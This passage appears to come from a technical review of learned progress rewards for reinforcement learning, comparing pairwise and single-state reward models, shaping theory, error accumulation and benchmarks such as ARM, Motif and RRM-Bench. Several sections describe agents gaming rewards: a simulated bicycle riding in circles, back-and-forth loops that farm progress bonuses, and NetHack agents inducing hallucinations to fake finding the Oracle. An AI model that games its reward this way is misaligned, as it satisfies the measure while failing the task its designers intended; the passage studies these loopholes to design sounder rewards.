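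A better experiment would compare the two models' rewards in the same form. Researchers could save both models every 50,000 steps and test each version on a fixed set of transitions that were already familiar at the first checkpoint. The set should include setbacks and pauses as well as progress, and the experiment should cover several tasks and training runs. For the single-state model, researchers would record the score, the difference between two scores, and the sign of that difference under the pairwise model's threshold.

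If the signs of the single-state differences were as stable as the pairwise rewards, the rounding would explain the contrast. But if the pairwise rewards still changed less often, taking two images as input would be a much more plausible cause.

A straight line fitted to the old and new scores would separate harmless changes from reordering. In the normalisation example, the new scores of the four familiar states fit this line exactly, apart from rounding:

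$$\text{new score} = 0.32 \times \text{old score} - 0.48$$

The −0.48 is the shift, and the 0.32 is the change of scale. Together they account for the whole change in the scores, so the model still ranks the states in the same order. Squeezing the scores could bend the line while keeping that order. If the model had forgotten, some states would lie far from any rising line, and pairs of them would have swapped places.

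The researchers could also isolate the possible causes one at a time. Freezing the mean and spread would remove drift from normalisation. Training a copy of the model for longer on only the old labels would show how much the scores move without any new states. Training two copies on identical labels from different random starting weights would show how much disagreement to expect from the starting weights alone.

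All of these tests measure consistency, but a reward model can be consistently wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a model trained on comparisons by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, by whether its probabilities match how often it is right, and by the behaviour it produces. A test of stability needs at least the accuracy measure. It could then count familiar transitions whose rewards change from correct to wrong separately from those whose rewards change from wrong to correct, because only the first kind of change is a fault.

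### Some scores should change

Because the VLM mislabels some pairs, some early rewards will be wrong, including some for transitions that are now familiar. If the first labels teach the model to reward approaching sheep and later labels correct the mistake, that reward should fall. A reward that stayed the same would be more stable but less useful. *Controllable AI* describes this problem as a reward going stale, and cites work that handles changing preferences by giving older comparisons less and less weight.

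The case for changing a reward model's scores is strongest for states the model has never seen. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately lowers its reward model's estimates while the policy is learning. The model receives the first image, the current image and a goal image, and estimates progress from 0 to 1. Like Robo-Dopamine's anchored estimates, its output is in effect a single-state score. It learns from expert videos labelled with elapsed time. It also estimates its own uncertainty, and the reward is lower when that is high.

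Early in training, an agent moves almost at random and reaches situations that never appear in the expert videos. The model may still give these situations high progress estimates. Ayalew and colleagues correct for this with *push-back*, in which they train the model towards 0.9 times its current estimate on images from the agent's own attempts, while still training it on the expert videos with the original labels.

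Suppose the model gives a progress of 0.60 to an image of the gripper hovering beside a door handle. If each update reaches its target exactly, the estimate falls to 0.54 after one update and to about 0.21 after ten. This drift is intentional. It should mostly affect unfamiliar states, because the expert labels keep raising the estimates for images that look like the expert videos.

Push-back improved results on several simulated robot tasks, especially opening a door and using a hammer. But when the task was to move the gripper to a target, performance declined as training went on, and it declined less without push-back. The robot had reached a high success rate within the first 10% of training, after which its own attempts looked much like the expert's. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back then penalised behaviour that was already good.

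A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the expert label for an image is 0.80, the agent now produces the same image, and both kinds of training carry equal weight. The estimate settles at about 0.73, because push-back trains the model toward 90% of whatever it currently returns. The familiar state loses some of its reward even though its original score was correct. Ayalew and colleagues suggest varying the factor of 0.9 during training, which could weaken the push-back once the agent's attempts resemble the expert's.

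## Can progress always be put on one scale?

Retraining can make a good set of scores worse, but for some tasks no good set exists. A single-state model places every state on one scale from worse to better, so it can't show steady progress in a task that repeats a cycle of states, because the score must return to its starting value. A pairwise model can reward every step of such a task, but only if its progress judgements don't sum to zero over the full cycle. A model that allows this can also reward an agent for repeating a cycle that achieves nothing.

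### Progress that adds up

Suppose a pairwise model returns a number *D*(A, B) for the progress from state A to state B. Its judgements add up if, for every three states,

$$D(A,B) + D(B,C) = D(A,C)$$

In the cow task, the progress from an empty meadow to a nearby cow plus the progress from there to a full bucket would then equal the progress from the empty meadow to the full bucket.

Any model with this property is a single-state model in another form. To prove it, choose any state O as a reference and give each state X the score *S*(X) = *D*(O, X). Applying the rule to O, A and B gives *D*(O, A) + *D*(A, B) = *D*(O, B), and therefore

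$$D(A,B) = S(B) - S(A)$$

Choosing a different reference state would add the same constant to every score, and subtracting one score from another would cancel it. The converse also holds, because the change in score from state A to state B plus the change from B to C always equals the change from A to C.

If a consistent network returns probabilities, the log-odds add from one comparison to the next, because the Bradley–Terry model sets them equal to the difference between two scores. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.70 to B being better than A, and the same probability to C being better than B. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, and multiplying them gives odds of 49 to 9 that C is better than A, which is a probability of 0.84.

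TimeRewarder's training labels give the signed time between two frames, so within each video the label from frame A to frame C equals the label from A to B plus the label from B to C. A model that matched these labels perfectly would return only differences between single-frame scores. Seeing both frames can still reduce the model's errors, but it doesn't let the model express a kind of progress that a single-state model could not.

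A weaker rule, that swapping two states flips the sign, doesn't guarantee that judgements add up. Rock, paper, scissors follows this rule, yet paper beats rock by 1, scissors beat paper by 1, and rock beats scissors by 1. The judgements of Höftmann and colleagues' relative critic do add up, but only because its network subtracts one state's number from another's.

The table shows what an agent would earn by going from A to B to C and back to A under four made-up sets of judgements:

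| Judgements | A to B | B to C | C to A | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Cyclic | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Cut to a sign | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inconsistent | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Only the cyclic judgements could contain information about the task that no single-state score can represent. In the row of signs, the states can be ordered, with C above B and B above A. The loop's total is +1 because rounding makes the large drop from C to A count the same as each smaller rise. In the last row, the extra 0.1 is the model's error. A loop that earns reward is therefore not evidence that the task is cyclic. Researchers could sum a pairwise model's outputs round many sets of three stored images, but they would still have to find out why the totals differ from zero.

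### RingWorld

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen et al.) illustrates the cyclic case with RingWorld, a small environment in which the agent has to keep moving clockwise round a closed loop. An agent trained on a pairwise reward learned the task, while one trained on a single-state reward failed.

No set of scores could make every clockwise step count as progress. If the ring has *n* positions, the changes in score over a lap are

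$$[S(2)-S(1)] + [S(3)-S(2)] + \dots + [S(1)-S(n)] = 0$$

because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Numbers that sum to zero can't all be positive. If the positions are the hours on a clock face and each scores its own number, eleven steps earn +1 and the step from 12 to 1 costs 11.

VLM-AR3L's single-state reward is the score itself, not the change in score, so it fails in another way. If one position scores higher than the rest and the agent can stand still, the agent earns the most reward by going there and staying. If all positions score the same, the reward gives no guidance.

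The labels matter here, but Chen and colleagues don't explain how they labelled RingWorld's pairs. Their usual question, which of two images better achieves the goal, has no natural answer for a ring. Nine o'clock is nine hours clockwise from twelve, but also three hours anticlockwise. "Keep moving clockwise" describes a movement, which a still image of a position doesn't show.

Suppose instead that a rule labels the pairs, marking as better whichever position is less than half a lap ahead, going clockwise. On a clock face, every position beats five others, loses to five and ties with the one opposite. All twelve have the same record, so the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when they all have the same score. The single-state model would predict 0.5 for every pair, and its loss would stay at 0.69 however many labels it received. A pairwise network could fit every label that wasn't a tie.

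With labels like these, the single-state model can't represent the goal, so the task's design guarantees that it will fail. RingWorld is therefore a valid counterexample to the idea that single-state scores suffice for every task. But it isn't evidence that pairwise rewards stay steadier during retraining, since the single-state model would fail even if nobody ever updated it. Chen and colleagues also don't report the number of runs or the final scores.

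The pairwise model also needs a suitable gap between its two images. VLM-AR3L normally compares images 16 steps apart. If the agent moved one position per step around a ring of 20, it would be 16 positions ahead of where it was in the first image. The half-lap rule would count this as four positions behind, so the model would penalize the agent for moving in the right direction. With a gap of 16, the rule works only if a lap takes more than 32 steps.

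The ten tasks in the main experiments do not include RingWorld, and none of them is cyclic. Chen and colleagues define success in each task as reaching a condition, such as the pole being within 5° of upright, the rope's ends being more than 95% of its length apart, or the agent having collected the milk. A single-state score could in principle rank the finished state above the others in every task, so if pairwise rewards help, the reason must be something other than cycles.

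Whether a task is cyclic also depends on what counts as a state. If the state included a lap counter, RingWorld would become an ordinary task with a score that keeps rising. After three laps and four hours, for example, the agent would be at 40. A model could also treat the last two images as one state and score the movement between them, but that is in effect a pairwise model. The limitation therefore applies only to scores for single positions.

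### The bicycle that rode in circles

If an agent can earn reward on every useful lap, it can also earn reward by circling uselessly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent in simulation to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

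A loop like this yields a net reward whenever moving closer adds more points than moving away subtracts. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for riding away. On a circle 40 metres across, it gets about 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and loses no points during the other, so it gains about 40 points per lap.

Chen and colleagues' hand-written reward for the cow task may contain the same loophole. Its bonus for approaching the cow is

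$$0.1 \times \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\ 0)$$

where *d*ₜ is the "shortest agent-to-animal distance at time *t*". The agent earns the bonus when the distance shrinks and loses nothing when it grows. If *d* is the current distance to the nearest cow, the agent can earn reward by stepping back and forth. If it is the shortest distance so far in the episode, a second approach earns nothing until the agent gets closer than ever before, and the loophole is gone. The definition fits both readings.

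### The shaping theorem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general way to add a progress reward without making loops profitable. They give each state a potential Φ and add to the task's own reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the agent's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping, which Event2Reward and Robo-Dopamine use with estimated progress as the potential. Over an endless run, the discounted shaping rewards are

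$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) + \dots = -\Phi_0$$

Everything but the starting potential cancels, as in Event2Reward, so the agent's route doesn't affect the total.

Shaping therefore lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*). If two actions are worth 5 and 4 and the state's potential is 0.6, they are worth 4.4 and 3.4 after shaping, so the first is still better. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) notes that the theorem covers both endless tasks and tasks of limited length.

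Going round a loop of *n* steps changes the agent's discounted reward by −(1 − γⁿ)Φ, where Φ is the potential of the state where the loop starts and ends. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step loop from a potential of 0.9 lowers the reward by about 0.09, so an agent riding a bicycle in circles would lose a little reward with every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, conversely, any added reward of another form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Other changes to the reward may still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that leave the best policies the same.

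This protection has a drawback in RingWorld, because shaping can't make any lap worthwhile, even a useful one. If shaping were the only reward, every policy would earn the same total, −Φ₀, and standing still would be as good as circling. The reward for laps has to come from the task itself. Robo-Dopamine and Event2Reward both have a separate reward for success, which shaping helps the agent find. VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F have no such reward, so they can't get the theorem's protection just by switching to shaping.

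The discount factor in the formula matters more than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues show what happens when an agent that discounts future reward receives the plain change in progress, Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Regrouping the sum gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t \;-\; \Phi_0$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of progress over time, minus a constant. The agent gets the most reward by reaching a high level of progress and staying there, which can make it avoid risks. Suppose a robot at 0.9 can attempt a final push that either finishes the task or drops the part and sends progress back to 0.4. If we ignore any success reward and what happens afterwards, the push gains 0.1 or loses 0.5, so it is worth trying only if it works more than five times in six. This is why success fell sharply when Tan and colleagues removed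 the discount from their formula.

### When the potential itself changes

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a reward model that retrains during policy learning supplies a changing one. Before 2012, some researchers thought that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved that it needn't settle at all, provided the shaping reward has the form

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

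where *t* is the time at which the agent arrived in *s*, and *t*′ the time at which it arrived in *s*′. The value subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the one added when it arrived, even if the model has since changed its estimate. The terms then cancel as before, leaving −Φ(*s*₀, *t*₀). Devlin and Kudenko illustrated the result with random potentials that never settle. The proof also assumes that the agent chooses actions by comparing their values, not by their absolute size, as most common methods do.

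Suppose the agent reaches a cow when the model scores that state at 0.6. An update then lowers the score to 0.3, and the agent moves to a state that the new model scores at 0.35. Under Devlin and Kudenko's condition, the program subtracts the old score, so the reward is 0.99 × 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.25. If the program used the new model for both states, the reward would be 0.99 × 0.35 − 0.3 = +0.05, and the agent would keep the extra 0.3 it earned under the old score. The easiest way to meet the condition is to update the model only between episodes, so that each episode uses one version.

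A replay buffer creates a further problem because it mixes rewards from old and new versions of the reward model. Suppose an old version gave state A a potential of 0 and state B 0.5, and a new version gives them 0 and 0.2. Ignoring the discount, the buffer may hold an old move from A to B with a reward of +0.5 and a new move from B to A with a reward of −0.2. Each reward was correct when the program stored it, but a critic that learns from both will treat the round trip as worth +0.3, and a policy that follows the critic may start going back and forth. Recomputing every stored reward after each update, as Wang and colleagues do in RL-VLM-F, removes the mismatch.

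These results weaken the objection that single-state scores drift. If a task has its own reward, and the agent receives the learned score only as a potential with matching values, drift doesn't change which policy is best. It may still slow learning, since the critic has to relearn its values whenever the potential changes. Drift does more damage when the score is the reward, as in RL-VLM-F and half of VLM-AR3L's sum, because an update can change what the agent is trying to achieve.

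### Two loops that pay

Robo-Dopamine's raw output, the hop, would reward useless loops if the agent received it directly. Forward and backward hops are fractions of different distances, so the hops for equal movements in opposite directions rarely cancel. In the earlier example, going from 0.4 to 0.7 and back earns 0.50 − 0.43 = +0.07, although the robot ends where it began.

For a loop between a lower progress value *a* and a higher one *b*, the two hops sum to

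$$\frac{b-a}{1-a} - \frac{b-a}{b} = \frac{(b-a)(a+b-1)}{b\,(1-a)}$$

The total is positive whenever *a* + *b* is greater than 1, that is, whenever the middle of the loop is past the halfway point of the task:

| Loop | Forward hop | Backward hop | Sum of hops | Sum of changes in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 and back | +0.22 | −0.67 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 and back | +0.50 | −0.43 | +0.07 | 0 |
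| 0.8 to 0.9 and back | +0.50 | −0.11 | +0.39 | 0 |

The incentive would be strongest near the end of the task, where a robot could push a plug almost into its socket, pull it back slightly and repeat. Early in the task, raw hops would instead penalize the robot for trying something and going back to try again.

Tan and colleagues avoid this by rebuilding the progress value from the hops and using it as a potential. In the middle loop of the table, rebuilt progress rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are +0.293 and −0.304, and their discounted sum is about −0.008.

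A reward that keeps only the direction of progress has another weakness. The following calculation was made for this reference and doesn't describe behaviour that Chen and colleagues observed. It uses VLM-AR3L's pairwise reward alone, with images 16 steps apart, and assumes that the model can detect a change in the distance to the cow only if the change is at least one block.

1. The agent starts 2 blocks from the cow and backs away at 0.05 blocks per step. Over 16 steps the distance grows by only 0.8 blocks, so the model notices nothing and the reward is 0. After 160 steps the agent is 10 blocks away.
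2. It walks back at 0.2 blocks per step, which takes 40 steps. Over 16 steps the distance now shrinks by 3.2 blocks, and the reward is +1.
3. Near each turning point, a comparison covers part of the retreat and part of the advance. Counting these step by step, the model gives +1 at 41 steps in each 200-step round and never gives −1.

The agent makes no net progress and earns 41 points a round. Filling the bucket earns it +1 and may end the episode.

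The agent can also exploit speed the other way round, by advancing slowly and retreating fast, even if the model notices every movement. If the model compares each image with the one just before it, the agent earns 80 for taking 80 short steps forward and loses 40 for going back in 40 steps, each twice as long. This is the loop from the "cut to a sign" row of the first table, spread over more steps.

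A trained agent might not find either trick. Slow retreats only work if they stay below the model's threshold, and a model that detects small movements well would penalize them. VLM-AR3L's agents may also reach the cow and milk it before they learn that hovering earns more reward. But a test of familiar transitions could miss the problem entirely, because an agent could keep gaining reward by repeating the first trick even if every reward in it stayed the same from one update to the next.

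Converting judgements into a progress estimate doesn't help if the model doesn't detect the retreats. Suppose Robo-Dopamine used only its step-by-step estimate, and the robot repeatedly advanced from 0.4 to 0.7 and slipped back too slowly for the model to detect. Each advance would add half of the remaining distance, so the estimate would rise from 0.4 to 0.70, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.96, passing the 0.95 threshold for success on the fourth advance. The anchored estimates guard against this because they don't depend on detecting the retreat.

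### Small updates that earn more than a large one

An agent can receive more reward than it should even if it never returns to an earlier state. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) found an example in exploration rewards, which an agent receives for changing its beliefs about how its environment works. Like relative reward models, these rewards compare a "before" with an "after", though they don't measure progress towards a goal.

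In their example, the agent knows that its environment is one of sixteen equally likely kinds, each identified by four unknown bits. It makes one choice at the start. One action reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three bits, one at a time, and the agent never learns the fourth. The table gives the total for each choice, without discounting, under four published ways of rewarding a change in belief:

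| Reward for each update | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared change in the probabilities) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in the probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger (squared change in their square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

Under the absolute and Hellinger rewards, the agent earns more by learning three bits one at a time than by learning all four at once. The absolute reward adds up the sizes of the changes in probability. When the agent learns one bit, eight of the sixteen possibilities double from 1/16 to 1/8 and the other eight fall to zero, for a total of 1. Each later bit also adds 1, so three bits earn 3. When the agent learns everything at once, one possibility rises by 15/16 and the other fifteen fall by 1/16 each, for a total of only 1.88. Viteri and colleagues show that the preference for three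 bits also holds with any discount factor from 0.9 up to 1.

The absolute reward measures the length of the path that the agent's beliefs take, and a path in several stages can be longer than a direct one. A progress reward has the same weakness if it is based on the size of each step and those sizes don't sum to the size of the overall change. The information and Brier rewards do sum this way on average, because each is the expected change in a single score for the agent's whole set of beliefs. Their expected total therefore depends only on the agent's starting and final beliefs.

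However, adding up isn't always enough to pick the better policy. In another of the paper's examples, a machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ring, or play with a display of random digits and colours. With any discount factor below 1, all four rewards favour inspection. Without discounting, the information reward totals 2 bits on average for every policy. An agent that plays for long enough removes almost all of its average uncertainty just by waiting for the alarm, so the total doesn't distinguish it from an agent that inspected the machine.

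## Long tasks and partly hidden states

In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen and colleagues found that adding a pairwise reward helped most in long or visually ambiguous tasks. Length and hidden states cause different problems. A long task takes many judgements, and their errors can add up. In a partly hidden task, the images may lack the information needed for a correct judgement, no matter how many the model compares.

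### How small errors add up

A program can estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1 by adding up *n* pairwise judgements. If every judgement is too high by *b*, the total is too high by *nb*. A bias of 0.01 per judgement adds up to 1.0 after 100 judgements, so a robot that has done nothing would appear to have finished the task.

Independent errors partly cancel. If they average zero and each has a standard deviation of σ, their variances add up to *n*σ², so the total error has a standard deviation of σ√*n*. With σ = 0.01, that is only 0.1 after 100 steps.

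Real errors probably fall between these two cases, because neighbouring images look alike and a model is likely to misjudge them in the same way. The table includes a made-up case in which the model repeats each error for ten steps. The last row shows the difference between the first and last single-state scores, since the scores in between cancel.

| Source of error | Typical error after 100 steps | After 500 steps |
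|---|---|---|
| Same error of 0.01 at every step | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Independent errors of about 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Errors of about 0.01, each lasting ten steps | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Last single-state score minus the first, each off by about 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Length alone therefore favours single-state scores, if the two kinds of model make errors of similar size. A pairwise model can accumulate less error by comparing images further apart. With a gap of ten steps, it needs 10 judgements to cover 100 steps, and a bias of 0.01 per judgement adds up to 0.1. But the bias may grow with the gap, since more can happen between the two images.

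Anchoring the total to a known value removes much of the remaining error. An attempt that ended in success must have a final progress of 1, so if the judgements add up to 1.2, the program can subtract the extra 0.2 in equal parts across the steps. This removes a constant bias completely. The total from independent errors is then largest in the middle of the attempt, where it is typically σ√*n*/2, or 0.05 in the 100-step example.

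That correction has to wait until the attempt is over. During an attempt, a program needs an anchor it can check at any time, such as the start and goal images in Robo-Dopamine. Even a small weight on such an anchor limits how much error builds up. If each new estimate is 90% running total and 10% a correct anchored estimate, a bias of 0.01 per step leads to an error of at most 0.09.

Accumulated error matters less if the agent receives each judgement as a reward and nobody uses the running total. When all episodes have the same length, a constant bias adds the same amount to every policy's reward, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But if the agent can end the episode by finishing the task, a positive bias rewards it for delaying. With a bias of 0.01 per step and a discount of 0.99, waiting forever would earn up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0, as much as the full distance from start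 to goal. A bias that depends on the agent's behaviour can do harm whether or not episode length is fixed, for example if the model scores waving the gripper as progress.

### ARM: three labels and a fixed finish

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied pairwise judgement to a long robot task. A two-armed robot has 120 seconds to pull one towel out of a messy pile, flatten it, fold it four times and put it in a box. The dataset of 972 episodes, about 20 hours in total, contains 809 expert demonstrations and 163 episodes with corrections of errors.

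An annotator compares two moments and labels the change as *progressing* (+1), *regressing* (−1) or *stagnant* (0), without having to decide whether a half-folded towel is 50% or 60% finished. In a test with five annotators, each labelled 250 samples this way in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they had to mark the boundaries between stages. The trained model then labelled further recordings automatically.

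The ARM model receives five observations taken one second apart, the written task, and the positions of the robot's joints. It predicts one of the three labels for each pair of neighbouring observations. ARM is a pairwise model in the sense used here, although the other observations give it some context. It also has a *completion head*, a separate output that estimates the probability that the task is finished. To build a progress curve, the program sets progress to 1.0 at the finished state and adds up the labels to get the earlier values.

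In one of the published examples, the robot adjusts the towel's edge before the last fold, and estimated progress drops from 86.15% to 84.62% in one second. These values equal 56/65 and 55/65, which suggests that one label moved progress by 1/65 in that episode. If so, a few wrong labels would have little effect on the estimate. With one label per second in an average episode of about 74 seconds, and 5% of the labels wrong by one step, the total error would be about 3 percentage points if the mistakes went in random directions and about 6 if they all went in the same direction.

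ARM's labels do not record how much the robot gained or lost. If a towel that took 30 seconds to fold comes undone in one second, the labels can record 30 steps forward and only one back. VLM-AR3L's rounded reward has the same weakness, although ARM's anchor at least keeps the finished state at 1.0.

#### What the policy learned from ARM

Mao and colleagues used the progress curve to weight demonstrations. The policy learned by imitation, with more weight on actions that were followed by progress. For a block of *H* = 32 actions starting at time *t*, the gain is

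$$\Delta G_t = (P_{t+H} - P_t)\,\frac{L}{\bar L}$$

where *P* is progress, *L* is the length of the episode and *L̄* is the average length. The last factor corrects for differences in length. One second of steady progress covers 1/60 of a 60-second episode but only 1/90 of a 90-second one. If the average episode lasts 75 seconds, the gain is 1/75 in both cases.

The researchers compared four ways of training the same robot controller:

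| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation of all episodes | 62.1% |
| SARM's progress scores and weighting | 78.5% |
| ARM's progress scores, SARM's weighting | 92.3% |
| ARM's progress scores and weighting | 99.4% |

The robot also worked faster with ARM, completing 32 towels an hour, compared with 24 with SARM and 18 with plain imitation. The two middle rows are the most useful comparison because only the reward model and its labels differ. SARM divides the task into stages and scores the current moment, so its progress curve tends to jump at stage boundaries and miss small setbacks within a stage. On 50 test recordings, its typical error was about 0.08, compared with 0.04 for ARM. ARM also correctly classified all 24 attempts as successes or failures, while SARM got 21 right.

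The success rates are good evidence that direction labels can work in a task with eight stages, but weaker evidence that a model can safely add up a long chain of judgements, because the training weights use only differences in progress over short stretches. Moving the whole progress curve up or down by 0.1 would leave every weight unchanged, so errors from early in the episode have little effect on later weights, and the anchor matters mainly for recognising success and setting the scale.

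ARM was also tested on only one task. The policy trained on fixed recordings without exploring, and the reward model was not retrained on new states, so the experiment can't show whether ARM's judgements would drift less than SARM's scores.

### NetHack without a pairwise reward

Single-message scores had already guided agents in NetHack, a much longer game. NetHack generates new dungeon levels each time and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps to win. The player sees only part of the dungeon and must remember what is elsewhere.

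*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses the short messages that appear on 10% to 20% of NetHack's screens, such as "You find a hidden door." The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of messages and chose the one that suggested more progress. The researchers trained a reward network on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss and then froze it. The network scores one message at a time, so it is a single-state model trained on comparisons.

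Before giving a score to the agent, they subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, then set every score below the median to zero. Finally, they divided the reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current episode. A message that gives a reward of 1 the first time gives 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, so its total reward in an episode never exceeds about 1.2.

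This last step prevents useless loops. Without it, agents kept trying to use armour and weapons that their action set did not let them handle. The count also makes the reward depend on the past, so the same message can earn different amounts within one episode. This change follows a fixed rule, unlike score drift.

An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task's own reward also made progress on tasks that required finding stairs to deeper levels, where agents with only the task reward always failed. On the hardest task, finding a character called the Oracle, agents succeeded about 30% of the time, but mostly through a loophole. They ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle, which the program counted as completing the task.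 When Klissarov and colleagues closed the loophole, agents still found the Oracle, though less often.

#### Labels that keep arriving

Motif needed a large collection of messages from agents that had already trained on the game score. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed this requirement with a system called ONI, which learns the reward while the agent plays. During two billion steps of play, a language model labelled about 810,000 messages. The researchers compared three reward models:

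- *Retrieval* stores the language model's verdict on each message, 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and looks it up when the message appears again. Messages without a verdict earn 0.
- *Classification* trains a network to predict the verdict, so it can also judge new messages.
- *Ranking* learns scores from comparisons, as Motif does.

The three versions differ in how much the reward for a previously seen message can change. With retrieval, it can change only once, when the message's label arrives. With classification, it changes only if the network's estimate crosses 0.5. With ranking, it is more prone to change because the set of labels keeps growing, so Zheng and colleagues replaced Motif's fixed mean and spread with running values from the agent's experience.

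A familiar message's score falls as the agent improves and the running mean rises. The researchers set below-average scores to zero, so the message earns no reward once the mean passes its raw score.

Ranking nevertheless performed about as well as classification. Classification, which used no earlier recordings, matched Motif on every task except the Oracle task. A running normalisation evidently did not prevent agents from learning, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much the scores changed or test ranking with a fixed normalisation.

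The choice of pairs mattered more. When the researchers removed duplicate messages before drawing pairs, the ranking version failed to learn. They suspect it was trained on too few comparisons with common messages, especially the blank one, whose reward the agent receives constantly.

Motif and ONI show that a long, partly hidden task doesn't require a pairwise reward, but neither paper tested one, so they don't show that it would have been worse. NetHack's messages also make single-state scoring unusually easy, because a message like "The door opens" describes a change, while an image of an open door doesn't show whether the agent opened it. The policies also had a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps, so the reward model wasn't the only part that dealt with what the agent couldn't see. The tasks took place early in the game, though an agent might have to survive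 thousands of steps to complete them.

### What a second image adds

Pairwise models have an advantage when a single state doesn't show the direction of movement. For example, one photograph of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether the drawer is opening or closing, but a second photograph from a moment earlier makes this clear.

Images of a closed drawer don't show whether a cup is inside. The robot may have seen someone put the cup there earlier, but a reward model that compares only the last two images lacks that information. To judge the robot's next move, the model needs a longer history or a camera with a better view.

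Liang and colleagues measured how much context helps on RRM-Bench-1K, their set of 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks, with natural mistakes included. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, which gave a progress score that can fall as well as rise. The researchers then checked whether 27 reward models and general-purpose models recognised the direction of each change from one second to the next.

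Seven general-purpose VLMs received two kinds of query. A *pair query* shows two observations from a video, and a *sequence query* shows observations from the whole video in order. The table gives the results for setbacks. *Recall* is the share of real setbacks that the model reported, and *precision* is the share of reported setbacks that were real.

| Model | Recall, pair query | Recall, sequence query | Precision, pair query | Precision, sequence query |
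|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.355 | 0.244 | 0.326 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.331 | 0.237 | 0.264 | 0.697 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.384 | 0.196 | 0.287 | 0.688 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.176 | 0.123 | 0.442 |

Switching from sequence queries to pair queries raised recall and lowered precision for all seven VLMs. About nine in ten of the changes in the test were advances, so 1,000 changes would include roughly 100 setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol would find about 36 of these setbacks with pair queries and falsely report another 73. With sequence queries, it would find 24 and falsely report about 9.

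Sequence queries often left the estimate unchanged, so they were not simply more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 92% of advances from pairs but only 60% from sequences. Adding up its pair judgements as +1 and −1 would give about 780, close to the true total of 800, because false setbacks and missed setbacks nearly cancel. That total could hide large errors in individual attempts. The test also left out moments when true progress did not change, and a model that scores these pauses as progress could build up a large bias.

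The comparison does not isolate the effect of judging pairs, because a sequence query also gives the VLM more context, requires a different kind of answer and includes later frames that an agent in the middle of an attempt wouldn't have. Among models built specifically to give robot rewards, pairwise ones had no clear lead. Robo-Dopamine 2.0's 4-billion-parameter version detected 52% of setbacks from one camera, with a precision of 0.16. Robometer, which scores the current moment, detected 26% with a precision of 0.18.

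Some mistakes are visible in every frame but still hard to recognise. General-purpose VLMs detected lost progress much more often when a robot had dropped something than when it had put an object in the wrong place. A dropped cup looks like a setback in any task, but a model has to check the instruction to tell that a cup placed neatly on the wrong shelf isn't progress. Even with a perfect view, direction alone is not enough to recognise that mistake.

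#### When the camera misses the decisive moment

More than a third of the single-camera views in RRM-Bench-1K did not fully show whether the robot had done its task. Liang and colleagues scored the same events from a clear view and a poor one, and nearly every model had a lower *macro-F1* with the poor view. This measure combines precision and recall and gives advances and setbacks equal weight. It fell from 0.582 to 0.527 for Robometer and from 0.514 to 0.452 for the 4-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine 2.0.

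None of the 27 models could indicate that the decisive view was missing. When no part of the task was visible, most models with pair queries still estimated that progress had occurred, while the estimates of VLMs with sequence queries stayed nearly constant. The pair models' false estimates are especially harmful in a running total because they accumulate.

VLM-AR3L's two-way check might catch false reports that depend on the order of the images. It would not help if the model wrongly counted the arm's movement as progress, because it could then give the same wrong answer in both orders.

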